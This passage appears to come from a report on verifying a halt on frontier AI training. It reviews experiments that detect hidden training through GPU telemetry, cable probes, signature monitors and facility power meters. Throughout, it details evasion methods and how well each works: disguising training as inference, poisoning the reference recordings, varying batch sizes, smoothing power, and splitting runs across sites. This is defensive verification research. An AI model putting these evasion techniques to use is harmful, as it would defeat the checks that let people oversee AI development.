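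GPU telemetry can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. On an H100, the built-in power reading samples only about a quarter of the running time. Rahman and Tajdari also compared the counters of one desktop GPU with a meter at the wall socket during 49 different workloads. For undisguised work the two agreed well, and each extra watt on the GPU's counter corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall. But some disguises kept the host computer's main processor busy, and the computer then drew 180–230 watts more than the GPU's counters registered, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

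### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can bypass the operator's software by measuring the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that clamps around a cable. Changes in the cable's current induce a voltage in the loop, so the coil detects fluctuations but not a steady current, and it needs no electrical connection to the chip. They clamped it around the power cable of a single H200 at the engineering firm amodo and made five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second.

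They made 930 recordings of undisguised work. Of these, 680 were of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They recorded each model ten times on each of four workloads: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a form of training that processes several batches before each update. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, ten times each.

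Their classifier uses two random forests, one to separate AI work from everything else and one to separate training from inference. The inputs are 30 numbers that describe the signal's shape: how its power is spread over different frequencies, how regularly it repeats, and what share of the time it is quiet. None depends on the strength of the current, so an operator cannot evade detection merely by drawing less power. The classifier correctly labeled 97% of recordings from models not used to fit it, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

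The fast sampling was mostly unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 95%, because nearly all the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. Cheaper instruments might therefore be enough, which matters if a verifier has to install thousands of them.

The most recognisable part of training is the optimiser update. During the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices and uses each number it fetches from memory many times, so the arithmetic units stay busy and draw a lot of current. The update does very little arithmetic on each weight, but it must fetch every weight, its gradient and its running averages, then write the new values back. The arithmetic units therefore spend most of the update waiting for memory, and the current dips.

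A rough calculation shows that the update spends far more time on memory access than on arithmetic. A model with 4 billion weights typically needs about 16 bytes per weight during training, or 64 GB. An H100 takes about 20 milliseconds to read that much once, while the arithmetic, at perhaps ten operations per weight, would take less than one millisecond. An operator can shorten the dip by updating fewer weights, as LoRA does, or break it up, but training requires updates of some kind.

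### Detection and cost of the disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference, using four strategies on all 17 models. The table gives detection rates for two classifiers, one fitted without any examples of disguised training and one fitted to examples of the three strategies not being tested. The ranges are 95% intervals across the models. The last column shows, for four models, how much more slowly disguised training processed tokens than ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model.

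| Disguise | Detected, no disguises in the fitting | Detected, other three disguises in the fitting | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added rule for dips | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

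Slowing the work down, the trick that worried Scher and Thiergart, did not defeat the classifier once it had been fitted on other disguises, even when the slowdown was about 40% instead of 20%. The most effective strategy resembled the one that gave Rahman and Tajdari the most trouble. Its updates took up only about 1% of a recording, so they hardly affected numbers calculated over the full five seconds.

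The added rule looks for the update directly. It compares the quietest 20 milliseconds of a recording with the typical level:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level).

A steady run of forward passes gives a depth close to 0, while recordings of the LoRA disguise typically reached about 0.68. If the depth exceeds a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, and more than half of the signal's power during the dip is at low frequencies, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The frequency test is meant to exclude idle or slowed chips, whose signal also dips but with a different kind of noise. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule produced no extra false alarms on their undisguised recordings. The rule did add a few when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

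An operator that loses 69% of its training speed needs more than three times as many chip-hours for the same job, which makes the job harder to fit within the chip-hours that a ledger leaves unexplained. But the figures may overstate the loss for a developer that serves customers, because Gargiulo and Kulp mixed training with decoy inference that had no other use. Such a developer could use its real customer traffic instead. It would still need more chips and more time, but customers would pay for part of the extra computing.

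The results are also difficult to apply to a commercial service because Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prefill, the first of the two stages of inference. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which involves heavy arithmetic. In the second stage, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. Prefill was a demanding test in one way, because it resembles the forward pass of training. But memory speed limits both decode and the optimiser update, so the dip may stand out less against decode than it did in their recordings.

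### A detector fitted only to declared work

Both classifiers depend on examples of prohibited work, including disguises that the verifier has thought of. Scher and Thiergart suggested an alternative in which an inspector first reviews an approved job's code and records the chip's power draw as the job's signature. After that, the inspector checks only that the power draw stays close to the signature. An operator would then have to make hidden training look like one particular job, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

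Baker and colleagues considered recording the signatures on the verifier's own chips. They warned that this could fail if someone had tampered with the hardware, and that an operator might run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. Kimpson (2026), also at amodo, was the first to test the idea with a probe, using an H200, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

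Kimpson made 62 runs, totalling 23.4 hours, with a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time, and the hidden work was training, disguised in several ways. In some runs, training and inference alternated on the chip. In others, which Kimpson calls co-location, they ran at the same time, and training used the capacity that inference left spare. The recordings were long enough to test the detector as a continuous monitor, which is how a verifier would use it.

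The check has four steps:

1. **Fitting.** Kimpson cut recordings of declared work into 680 windows of five seconds and reduced each to 25 numbers much like those of Gargiulo and Kulp. An isolation forest then modelled them. Each of its 500 trees divides the windows again and again at random values. A window that resembles many others takes many divisions to separate from the rest, while an odd one separates quickly and gets a high score.
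2. **Setting the threshold.** The forest scored 340 more windows of declared work, half decode and half idle, from a different day. Kimpson set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, which came to 0.629. By construction, 5% of these windows lie above it.
3. **Monitoring.** A five-second window moves along the live signal one second at a time, and the detector flags each window that scores above the threshold.
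4. **Raising an alarm.** An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold, and ends after five in a row below it.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows of hidden training under every disguise, although it was fitted without any examples of training. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson's count of found episodes includes 47 for which an alarm was already on when the training began. In all 188 episodes, training alternated with inference. The co-location results come from earlier recordings that Kimpson made while developing the method.

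The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and serving for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during serving, but the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. A verifier watching a large cluster would need a much tighter bound on this rate.

The margin between permitted and hidden work was also thin. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and hidden training from 0.66 to 0.71. In the run that came closest to passing, training and inference ran side by side without pausing, and the lowest window scored 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold moved as high as 0.641.

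For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to examples from the same H200, including examples of training. It did nearly as well, finding all 188 episodes and every co-located window, but it raised three false alarms during the half-hour of decode. Classifiers fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings transferred less well. The one fitted without disguised examples missed the co-located run. The one fitted with them caught it, but labelled every window of declared prefill as training. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's reconstruction reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%. Still, a classifier that labels all prefill as training would be useless at a company whose main business is answering prompts.

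### Loud and silent failures

The signature check is only as reliable as its reference, which consists of the recordings used for fitting and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson damaged the reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms.

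| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 188 of 188 episodes found | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode only for fitting, decode and idle for the threshold | 0 of 188 episodes found | No alarms | Silent |
| Complete, plus some training among the threshold recordings | Closest disguise missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
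| Complete, plus some full fine-tuning among the fitting recordings | Other full fine-tuning missed entirely | No more windows flagged than before | Silent |

The silent failure in the third row came from leaving idle time out of the fitting, not from cheating. Idle time therefore looked unusual and scored high. Because it was still among the recordings used to set the threshold, it raised the threshold to 0.786, well above the scores of hidden training. An inspector who forgot one routine workload during fitting could cause the same failure.

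An operator could also corrupt the reference on purpose by training while the inspector records what is supposed to be declared work. Since the threshold is the 95th percentile, it lands among the training scores once training makes up about 5% of the recordings that set it. In Kimpson's test, that took 18 windows, or 90 seconds of signal. The recordings used for fitting were nearly as vulnerable to some kinds of training. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of those windows, the check no longer flagged a separate full fine-tuning run, although it still caught LoRA. Hiding the side-by-side run required training in 60% of the windows.

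So inspectors have to witness the recordings and make sure only the declared job is running. Kimpson compares this with the verification of nuclear warheads, where inspectors match each weapon against a template and the hard part is showing that the template came from a real warhead. Domestic inspectors have an easier task because they can read the code and start the job themselves on a freshly wiped machine that is disconnected from everything else. This would be a lot of work at a developer with hundreds of different jobs, but it needs no new technology.

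The recordings should also cover several days. Kimpson tried references of about four minutes, each from a single decode run. They flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of the same run. The full reference, which drew on more than one day, flagged 0.6% of decode windows on the test day.

A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, so the verifier also needs to run known training as a test signal and check that the monitor flags it. A single test would have exposed the failure in the third row of the table, where the monitor flagged 0.17% of plain training windows, because a working monitor flags all of them. However, plain training is too easy a test to reveal subtler damage. After the 18 windows had raised the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of plain training but missed the side-by-side run completely. A useful test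 signal has to resemble declared work as closely as well-disguised training would. The verifier therefore still needs examples of hidden training, even though the fitting does not use them.

### What an alarm means

A verifier can use a classifier to test whether a chip is training, or a signature check to test whether its workload is the declared one. If a classifier flags a chip that the operator declared as inference, the verifier has direct evidence of a false declaration and probably of a breach. If a signature check flags it, the verifier knows only that the signal departed from the reference.

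In Kimpson's test, the signature monitor sounded an alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared non-AI work, such as plain matrix multiplication. The classifier raised no alarm. The signature monitor also flagged a run that did the full training computation but discarded every update, so no model improved. A higher score does not mean that training is more likely, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored about the same.

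Kimpson therefore treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly. The cause might be a new version of the serving software or a mistake in the declaration. Inspectors could start with the job's code, because Scher and Thiergart's method already assumes they can get temporary access to it. A halt law would have to require operators to declare every workload and promptly report changes. Otherwise an undeclared job would not be a violation, and the alarms would have little legal force.

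A detector can also be built from examples of training alone. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes one fitted only to power readings from the training of Llama language models. It placed the training of Qwen, another family of language models, close to its reference and inference further away. It also placed the training of an image-recognition model far away, which would be a drawback under a ban on all training.

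Neither a classifier nor a signature check is well suited to most versions of a halt, because these permit maintenance fine-tuning. If a chip is declared as running fine-tuning, a classifier that detects training on it only confirms the declaration. With a signature check, once inspectors add a permitted full fine-tuning job to the reference, other full fine-tuning may pass as declared work. This happened with Kimpson's corrupted reference, and it could also happen with an honest one. A verifier might reduce this risk by keeping a separate reference for each job and applying the fine-tuning reference only on the chips and days declared for it, but forbidden post-training declared as maintenance would still get through.

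### Conditions and jobs that nobody has tested

Both probe experiments measured one GPU at a time. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, which pause to exchange gradients, and these pauses may make the runs easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that they do. The two researchers caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, but only within single machines of up to eight.

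Covering every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would take 100,000 probes. The verifier could instead sample a few hundred chips at random, as in Shavit's scheme, but the operator can see where the probes are and could schedule hidden work on other chips. To prevent this, the verifier would have to fit the other chips with dummy probes that the operator can't tell from working ones, or move the probes without warning.

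The permitted work in these experiments was much simpler than a commercial service. Kimpson's reference covered one very small model. A large developer serves many models to many users, its prompts vary in length, its traffic changes by the hour, and its engineers update the software often. Nobody has measured how many recordings a reference for such a service would need, or whether a reference broad enough to cover the service would also cover hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari used much larger models, up to 671 billion weights for inference, but did not test a service with many simultaneous users either. Kimpson also did not test small amounts of LoRA training mixed into inference, which was the disguise that worked best against both classifiers, or an operator that adjusts its disguise in response to the detector.

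None of the three experiments covered reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for a halt that forbids post-training. When the same chips generate attempts and then update the weights, the signal might resemble the training episodes that Kimpson hid within inference, and the check would have a good chance of detecting them. But developers can also assign the two tasks to separate groups of chips. A probe on a chip that generates attempts would then record ordinary inference, with occasional interruptions while the chip loads new weights. Only the chips that update the weights would show training, and they could be a small share of the chips in the job.

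The experiments also did not compare inference for research with inference for customers. Both consist of prefill and decode, often with the same model, so there is little reason to expect the GPU's current to differ. Research agents may work on longer tasks, but many customers' agents do too. Even a perfect detector of training on every chip would not detect research done through inference.

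## Power meters on a whole facility and the computation they can miss

Fitting a probe to every accelerator would be a huge task, but a cluster draws its electricity through far fewer feeds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Its power passes through 60 main switchboards, so each one feeds about 1,400 GPUs. A verifier could put its own sealed meters on feeds like these and read them without trusting the operator's chips or software.

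Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a normal-looking power reading only weakly limits how much undeclared computation could be hidden. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they found that power readings can reveal when most large training runs are under way, at least in simulations.

### How much hidden work fits under a reading

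Every operation uses energy, so a power reading ought to limit how much a chip has computed. The relation is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where the overhead is what the chip draws even when it does no arithmetic. If the energy per operation were fixed, the verifier could subtract the overhead, divide, and get the amount of computation. But the energy per operation varies, and the operator controls most of what makes it vary.

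Number format affects the energy per operation most. On Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation on 32-bit numbers took about 13 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers. The data also matter, because a chip's circuits use energy mainly when bits switch between 0 and 1. Multiplying zeros switches few bits, and the most demanding data took nearly twice as much energy. The third factor is voltage, which rises with the chip's clock speed. Energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 10% below normal voltage to 10% above raises it by about half. This figure comes from device physics because the computing centre the researchers used did not let them set the clock speed.

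The meter measures only the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, so a few energy-intensive operations can produce the same reading as many that use little energy.

The bound on hidden work assumes a perfect meter. It also assumes that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to confirm by re-running samples of it. The derivation then has four steps:

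1. The verifier knows what work the operator declared, but not exactly how much energy it took. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier must accept any total up to the declared work at its highest plausible cost plus the highest plausible overhead.
2. A dishonest operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeps the overhead low. The energy it saves is available for hidden work.
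3. Dividing the saved energy by the cost of one hidden operation gives the number of hidden operations that the energy can pay for.
4. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

The smaller of the two limits applies:

β(*h*) = min[ *sh* + *b*, (1 − *h*)γ ].

The table defines the symbols and gives their values for an A100 that does its declared work in 16-bit numbers and its hidden work in 8-bit integers. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

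| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β | The most hidden computation the reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the period at full speed in the declared format | The result |
| *h* | The share of that capacity the declared work uses | The operator's choice |
| *s* | The range in the energy cost of a declared operation, divided by the cost of a hidden one | (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14 |
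| *b* | The range in overhead power, divided by the power needed to run hidden operations at the declared format's full speed | 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26 |
| γ | The chip's top speed in the hidden format, divided by its top speed in the declared format | 2 |

More declared work gives more cover for hidden energy use but leaves less free time. The worst case is where the two limits meet:

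*h* = (γ − *b*) ÷ (*s* + γ) ≈ 0.42, which gives β ≈ 1.16.

The same result can be expressed in watts. At *h* = 0.42, the chip does 131 trillion declared operations a second. The verifier has to allow 143 watts for uncertainty in the energy those operations use and 41 watts for uncertainty in the overhead. Those 184 watts can power 361 trillion hidden operations a second, which is more than the chip's top speed of 312 trillion in the declared format.

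The value of β can exceed 1 because it measures hidden work in units of the declared format's capacity. The declared work leaves 58% of the time free, and the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so hidden 8-bit work could reach 1.16 times the declared format's capacity for the full period. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this the realistic figure for hidden training of a frontier model, since they do not consider 8-bit integers viable for training one. That reasoning does not cover hidden inference by research agents, because developers can run finished models in 8-bit formats.

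### A schedule that fools the meter, and the checks that help

The bound assumes the operator can reach the lowest energy use for everything at once, which may not be possible. To find out how much computation a real schedule could hide, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of ten-second tests on another A100. One run did the declared work on data that takes a lot of energy to process. The other did the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, the hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity without pushing the total above what an honest run might draw. The formula gives 0.72 for that level of declared work. The true worst case for this meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

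An operator can hide operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity and still make the totals match, but the amount of useful research it could hide this way is probably much smaller. The hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, about as much as multiplying zeros, which computes nothing of value. When Kimpson and colleagues ran layers of a real language model in an 8-bit format, each operation used at least 2.5 pJ. At that rate, the same saved energy would have powered only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity. A developer also has little control over the data its customers send, so it could not easily run the declared work on data that takes less energy to process.

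Extra information brings the bound down. Each row of the table keeps everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| A meter, and confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running declared work at the same clock speed to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
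| An assumption that the chip's overhead is that of a machine in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The last two rows are assumptions about the operator's behaviour, which the verifier cannot measure. The second row also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready to deploy. An antenna beside the rack might pick it up, but nobody has shown that this works well enough. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1 even if the verifier re-runs the work. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's own chips use almost exactly as much energy as the operator's. If they differed as much as chips from different makers might, the figure would be 0.54.

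If the same 5.9% share applied to the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would come to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, more than twice the computation needed to train the successor model discussed earlier. A power reading therefore limits undetected computation no more tightly than a good ledger does, although the operator can't edit the reading.

The share of computation that a meter can miss may be larger for a whole building. All the measurements come from one model of GPU, read through its own energy counter, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to many chips behind one meter. A building's feed also carries the power for cooling. Meta's planners set aside about 10% of each switchboard's capacity for cooling and other machinery, and Ardestani and colleagues report that demand can briefly exceed the plan on hot days. A verifier would have to meter the cooling separately,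 or changes in cooling power caused by the weather could exceed the power used by the hidden work.

The bound is more useful for chips that are supposed to stand idle, as they might under a rule that reserves all computing for customers. With no declared work, *h* is 0 and only *b* remains, which is about 0.05 for hidden work as energy-intensive as the language-model layers. Part of the range in overhead also came from a chip that was still settling after heavy work, whereas a chip that has been idle for hours has already settled.

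### The rhythm of a large training run

A verifier can learn more from how the power changes from moment to moment. Each time the chips in a large training run pause to pool their gradients, their power drops. Because they all pause together, the drops add up and appear on the meter for the whole building. Customers' requests arrive at different times, so the fluctuations of the servers handling them partly cancel out.

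Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this pattern in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effects on the electricity grid. In their model, each training run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power falls by about 30% on average during the pauses. Kimpson and colleagues used the model to simulate what a facility meter would record.

A simple search for a signal at one frequency works badly, because the rhythm drifts. Every training step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where the signal also wanders. Their tracker works on five minutes of readings at a time:

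1. It divides the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
2. It compares each frequency's strength with the median for that frame and takes the logarithm of the ratio, *L*. A frequency that stands out has a high *L*.
3. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path earns the *L* of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency:

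   score = (sum of *L* − number of steps) ÷ 36.

4. It reports training if the best score is above a threshold.

A real rhythm gets a high score because the path can change frequency to follow it with little penalty. Random fluctuations may be strong in one frame, but they seldom continue at a similar frequency in the next. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the tracker avoids trying them all by using the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best path to each frequency at each frame.

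Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it. The tracker then detected all runs whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those with the most drift. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of those with a small drift and 23% of those with a larger one.

The meter can be far slower than the single-GPU probes. Two readings a second are enough if each averages over no more than half a second. With an average over a full second, most of a once-a-second swing cancels out, and detection falls to 32%. A meter that filters out fast changes before it samples would need about 3.4 readings a second. Meta's power-management system takes readings one to three seconds apart, so a verifier probably could not rely on the meters a data centre already has.

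### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises at 46 settings in all, assuming the operator knew exactly how the tracker worked. The tracker caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of the settings. Random pauses between training steps hid up to 24% of five-minute windows, but a run disguised this way took 159% longer to process the same data.

The only disguise that worked well was varying the amount of data in each training step, which makes some steps take much longer than others and breaks up the rhythm. One version hid 55% of windows and the strongest hid 73%. Neither slowed data processing, because the chips never had to wait, but both made the model learn less from the data.

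The reason is that larger batches bring diminishing returns. An optimiser update based on a batch of size *B* makes a fraction

*B* ÷ (*B* + *B*ₙ)

of the progress of an ideal update, where *B*ₙ measures how much the gradients vary from one example to the next. In the tests *B*ₙ was about 14 units of data, and ordinary training used 8 units per update. A batch of 8 makes 36% of the ideal progress, while a batch of 64 makes 82%. The larger batch uses eight times the data for little more than twice the progress.

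To measure the lost efficiency, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation to reach the same quality, and the version that hid 73% needed 93% more. Retuning the optimiser reduced the 93% to 81%. Nobody knows whether these penalties would be similar for models thousands of times larger. If they were, hiding the successor model from the ledger example with the second version would nearly double its 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, making it harder to fit into the capacity that the records leave unexplained.

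A verifier can also watch for much longer than five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows of a whole day by turning each one into a factor,

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*),

where *p* is roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. A window in the top 1% multiplies the running total by 5, while a typical window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, there were three.

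With the 55% disguise, the test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. With the 73% disguise, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. But the 87% is an average over runs with different rhythms, and the disguise works best at around one cycle a second. For 25 of the 200 runs, the total did not tend to grow, so even months of watching would not have exposed them. An operator that knew this could choose a rhythm from the safe range and have a much better than 13% chance of escaping.

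### What the simulations leave open

The power readings in these tests are all simulated. Ko and Zhu took their figures for training from published measurements, but detailed power data from large AI facilities are not public. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their model of customer inference. They deliberately made it vary more than the training did, but they have not compared it with a real service.

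A real training run may also have a slower rhythm than the tracker covers. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) used a published power trace from large-scale training in which the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart. This is less than 0.05 cycles a second, far below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3. The verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but a 16-second frame is shorter than one such cycle, so the frames would have to last minutes and the verifier would need longer recordings.

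Other work can have a rhythm like training's. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five examples, including a non-AI program that runs in a regular loop, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Three classifiers that used the tracker's score or other features of the signal labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. Some ordinary AI services might also cause false alarms, because a group of servers that only reads customers' prompts, or a large overnight batch of inference, could fall into a steady cycle. An alarm is therefore only a reason to investigate, as with the signature check on single GPUs.

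The size of the run matters more for a halt. In the main tests, a single job used 90% of the computing power, and the tracker had to classify it as training or inference. The other 10% went to four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, each using 1.25%, equivalent to 1,250 chips in the example cluster. The recordings treated as training-free also contained these eight jobs, so the threshold treats them as normal. The tracker is designed to find one dominant run and isn't designed to find small experiments. An eight-chip job would be more than a hundred times smaller than each of the jobs it ignores.

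A developer breaking a halt would probably run the hidden training alongside inference for its customers, and the tests barely cover that case. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the power to as little as 20%, and the tracker still detected it, but the rest of the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs rather than to noisy customer inference. In a separate test, training drew half the metered power and unrelated work drew the other half, and the three classifiers detected the training every time. Nobody has established how far below half training's share could fall before the classifiers missed it.

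Meters on individual switchboards would help. A training run on 1,400 of Meta's 83,000 GPUs would be under 2% of the whole site's load, but it could be nearly all the load on one switchboard. An operator might respond by spreading the job across all 60 switchboards, which would make the network somewhat less efficient. The verifier could then look for the same faint rhythm on many meters at once. This seems promising, since there is no reason for the power use of separate customer services to rise and fall together, but it is untested.

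### Power smoothing

Data centres have a good reason to remove this rhythm even when they have nothing to hide. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while it computes and 7 while it communicates. Generators can't adjust that quickly, and repeated swings can damage them. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-connection requirements that would limit the size and frequency of such swings. A verifier should therefore expect large sites to smooth their power, and the method they choose strongly affects what a meter can show.

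Meta's software fills the dips in power use by running dummy calculations on each GPU. These use up to nearly 800 watts per GPU, and the software reduces them when real work needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that this slowed applications by less than 3% and completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power use. Of the disguises whose cost Kimpson and colleagues estimated, the best nearly doubled the cost of training. Smoothing could hide the rhythm with a slowdown of a few per cent, plus the cost of the extra electricity.

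The simulations are more encouraging. Kimpson and colleagues filled the dips in power to varying degrees, and the tracker detected every run. But their simulated training run replaced noisy inference that would otherwise have drowned out small background jobs, so the tracker may have been detecting some of those jobs instead. Meta's result comes from a working cluster, but Meta checked only that the power swings were safe for its equipment and the grid, so it is unknown whether a sensitive tracker could still find a trace of the rhythm.

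Dummy calculations also weaken the check on total energy. If a verifier accepts the large amount of power they use as normal, an operator could replace some of them with hidden work. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), Nvidia has a similar "power burner" mode that steadies the load when jobs end, so the practice may become common. A halt law could require operators to declare any such software and let inspectors check that the declared software is what is running.

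Batteries avoid this problem because they do not add computation. Jensen and colleagues built a battery unit that sits between a rack of GPUs and the building's supply, charging when the rack's demand falls and discharging when it rises. Their 10-kilowatt prototype cost about $3,500 in parts and works with any training job. Above about 0.016 cycles a second, it weakens fluctuations in proportion to their frequency. At one cycle a second, it leaves about a sixtieth of the swing, so a 30% dip shrinks to 0.5%. A precise meter might still detect the dip, because the battery also weakens the surrounding fluctuations and the tracker responds only to the contrast between them. Kimpson and colleagues did not model such a battery, and they accept that one large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the signal.

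One proposal is to put the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This is easy if one large battery serves the whole building. If every rack has its own battery, the meters have to go on the racks too, and Meta's site would need about 2,300 of them instead of 60. No meter position helps if the chips run dummy calculations, because the chips themselves then draw steady power.

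A third method staggers the start times of several training jobs so that one job's power peaks coincide with another's dips. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delays of a few seconds, which are trivial for jobs that last hours. Staggering could weaken the combined rhythm at the main supply, but a meter on a feed that serves only one of the jobs would still record that job's rhythm.

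### Training spread over several sites

An operator can also split a training run among several sites. Pooling gradients at every step requires very fast connections. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average the changes, which requires far less communication. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several linked clusters from decentralised training on computers that a community contributes. They warn that the shift away from single clusters makes training harder to detect and shut down. A developer under a halt is more likely to use linked clusters than community computers.

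Splitting a training run across large sites does not remove the regular cycle in its power use. The chips at each site still have to pool their gradients at every step, so a meter there would record a similar cycle from a smaller run. Splitting does help the operator hide the run, because training becomes a smaller share of each site's load and customer inference can mask more of it.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models the extreme case, in which no site has more computing power than 16 H100s and the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections. Each site would be too small to find by its power use or heat. The table gives the cheapest arrangement for completing each of three amounts of training within two years.

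| Training computation | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The 34-site run would produce a model only as good as one that a single cluster could train with about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly because each site has too little memory for a model of the best size. If a halt lasted six months, an operator would need at least four times as many chips to finish the same run before the halt ended.

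A company with large data centres could run such groups inside its own buildings, which is the more worrying possibility. Thirty-four groups of 16 chips make 544 chips, about 0.5% of the example cluster. Each group would have a weak rhythm, out of step with the others, and together they might look like the small jobs that the tracker accepts as background. Nobody has simulated this at a facility meter. Post-training would be a natural candidate for this approach because it is easier to divide than initial training.

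### Which jobs a facility meter separates

| Job | Total energy | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Successor training | Cannot rule out a run that uses several per cent of capacity | Good evidence if the run dominates a feed and nothing smooths the power |
| 2. Post-training | The same | Possible for long fine-tuning; untested for reinforcement learning |
| 3. Small experiments | Too small to notice | Too small to notice |
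| 4. Agents' research | Same as other inference | Usually none |
| 5. Customer inference | Same as other inference | Usually none, but regular batches could cause false alarms |
| 6. Safety work and maintenance | Cannot be told from other work | Large fine-tuning jobs could look like forbidden training |

The tracker might not detect reinforcement learning, because the model may spend minutes generating attempts between updates. The main cycle could then be much slower than the one the tracker looks for, although the updates themselves may contain a faster cycle.

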